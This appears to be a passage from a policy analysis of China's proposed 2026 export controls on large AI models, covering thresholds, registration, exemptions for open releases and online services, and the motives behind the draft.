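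The hackers needed no permission from Alibaba or Beijing because they used a copy of Qwen available through Hugging Face. China could truthfully say that it had not decided to give Russia a model. But it couldn't keep the model from Ukraine either, so open release is a poor way to help one side in a war.

China has also benefited from model weights released abroad. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military question-answering tool on Meta's Llama.

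### The July meetings and Announcement 48

In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export restrictions. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, describes consultations with the country's large AI and chip companies. Officials had begun preparing the draft in the first half of the year, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster. Two lawyers who joined the discussions told the account that officials kept adjusting some of the technical criteria as the industry developed.

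On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives three thresholds for large models: training that took at least 10^26 operations, a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking for certain capabilities at the time of export. The licence would cover a model's core technology, which includes its weights, source code and architecture.

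The first two thresholds are fairly clear, but the third could cover many models. ChinaTalk reports that a model could qualify by its overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and that the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. A fairly weak model could therefore need a licence because it was cheap to train and widely used.

The ministries also introduced a registration requirement that took effect the same day. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Registration is not a licence, and companies judge for themselves whether they need to register. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may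 be aimed at open releases, according to ChinaTalk. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with a registration system.

### Does a model need to have used "important data"?

News reports and law firms disagree about which models the draft covers. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times says it covers models that are trained on "important data" and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. Chinese regulators use "important data" to mean information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. If the report is correct, a developer could avoid the controls by keeping such data out of its training set.

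The annex to the announcement doesn't support this reading. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) finds separate entries in the annex for models trained on important data and for the core technology of large models. Meeting any one of the three thresholds is enough for the second entry. Akin also lists the two separately. A model with 2 trillion parameters would therefore need a licence even if its developer had used no important data.

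The data entry also has exceptions. One applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and haven't substantially improved core research abilities in the field concerned, the developer has taken security measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. Another applies if the public can legally obtain the data. A model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, could not go abroad at all.

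Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these entries can apply even when the data never leave China. A company that keeps its training data in Beijing and sends only the weights to a foreign customer may still be exporting a restricted model. Such a restriction makes sense because weights can reveal some of the data.

### What the draft exempts

The Commerce Ministry explained the exemptions in answers to reporters, which the technology site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprinted. They depend mostly on how a model leaves China. For a model on the restricted list, the proposed rules are:

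| How foreigners get the model | Who holds the weights | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Online service or app | The developer | No export licence |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | The developer | Automatic licence available |
| Installation at a foreign customer's site | The customer | Ordinary licence |
| First open release | Anyone | Automatic licence available |
| Copy of an already published model | Anyone | Outside the controls |
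| Lightweight version on a phone or laptop | The device's owner | No export licence |

An automatic licence is supposed to let an export go ahead almost as soon as the company files for it. The ministry hasn't yet given all the details or defined how small a "lightweight" version must be. The automatic licence is meant for restricted technologies, so a company that wanted to publish a model on the prohibited list for the first time couldn't use it.

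The ministry says the measures aren't directed at any country. The state broadcaster contrasts this with American policy, which it says divides countries into tiers and camps. But the ministry promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. So China might still favour its partners, although the draft has no list of trusted countries like the one the United States published in January 2025.

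### Which models would need a licence

ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI figures, names four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Baidu has kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, so it is the clearest example of a model that would need a licence. The Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) says the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would not need one because they are already public. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters. It ranks in the global top ten, but DeepSeek has published its weights too.

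The computing threshold wouldn't have covered any Chinese model released by 20 October. The largest training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. This is partly because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. At six operations per active parameter for each token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

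The size threshold therefore matters more, but it's also easier to get around. A developer can build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, or publish a larger one before the rules become final. Staying below the threshold will get harder if models keep growing. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

### Since the comments closed

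The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note the Korean law firm Yulchon posted on 1 December, says the ministries will decide the final scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still describes the changes as proposals. Law firms sometimes post such notes weeks after writing them, so both could predate a final catalogue.

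Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of leading models under the new registration system. On 22 October, the state media outlet 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then completed open releases and foreign licensing. State media had an interest in reassuring foreign users, but Moonshot did publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after registration began.

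### How much of this copyability explains

The draft restricts the weights file but not the online service, which is what a government worried about copying would do. It also distinguishes between weights on a developer's own cloud abroad and weights at a customer's site. The ministry calls the developer's cloud relatively controllable, which implies that p is lower when the developer keeps custody of the weights.

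The proposed treatment of open releases is harder to explain as an attempt to keep control of the weights. A company would face stricter rules for sending its weights to one foreign customer than for publishing them for everyone, as under the American rule of 2025. If China were concerned only about losing control of the weights, it would be strictest about publication.

China may be keeping the option to block releases later. Under the draft, a company would have to file before first releasing a restricted model, so officials would know about the release while they could still stop it. They could later replace the automatic licence with an ordinary one, which would be much quicker than creating a licensing system after a dangerous model had appeared.

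They would have more reason to do this if Chinese companies took the lead. In the earlier example, publication was worth 20 to China while the United States had better models. Suppose a Chinese company built a model that no American company could match, and giving it to the United States would cost China another 80. The total would be

60 − 10 − 30 − 80 = −60

A leading model would also attract more users, so the gain might be larger than 60, but it would have to exceed 120 for publication to be worthwhile. China isn't in this position yet, because its open models still trail the best closed ones by a few months. It therefore has some reason to prepare for restrictions but little reason to impose them now.

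### Intellectual property, hacking and imitation

Protecting intellectual property explains more of the draft than copyability does. Besides the weights, the draft would control architecture designs, intermediate versions of a model, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. American companies could learn from these even if their own models were better. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, says in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalogue can help stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies.

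The proposals for medicine and solar power also restrict the transfer of technology. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that a Chinese company couldn't sell a proprietary gene-therapy platform abroad but could license it to foreigners while keeping ownership. An AI company could likewise sell the use of its technology without giving up the technology itself. The solar entries cover techniques unrelated to AI, such as making very thin silicon wafers.

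The registration of foreign takeovers seems to come from the case of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to 荣's article. China ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The main problem was the potential loss of a company and its engineers, rather than copying. In ChinaTalk's view, the new rules would let officials block such a sale as an export, even if the company had moved abroad.

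The ministry gives safety as its first reason. Global Times quotes a spokesperson warning that non-state actors could use AI to attack infrastructure, defence systems and government networks. This explains why the draft would prohibit exports of certain tools for generating malicious code and require licences for some that find flaws in software. The size thresholds for general models are harder to explain this way, since size is a poor guide to how well a model can hack. GLM-5.3, the model that could attack Firefox cheaply, is below the 2-trillion threshold. A government mainly afraid of hackers would also worry about online services, as Washington did in June, but the draft exempts them.

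China has clearly borrowed something from the United States, though perhaps only the 10^26 threshold and some of the drafting. The United States used the same threshold in a 2025 rule, and the ministry says it consulted international practice. But the American rule didn't include the size and ranking thresholds that would affect Chinese models today, and the United States had withdrawn it before China began its draft.

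These explanations could be tested if a Chinese company built the world's best model and wanted to publish it. A government that mainly wanted to protect the company's property would probably let the company decide. One that feared hacking would first test what the model could do. If China refused simply because no American company had anything as good, that would be much stronger evidence than the October draft that it wanted to protect its lead.
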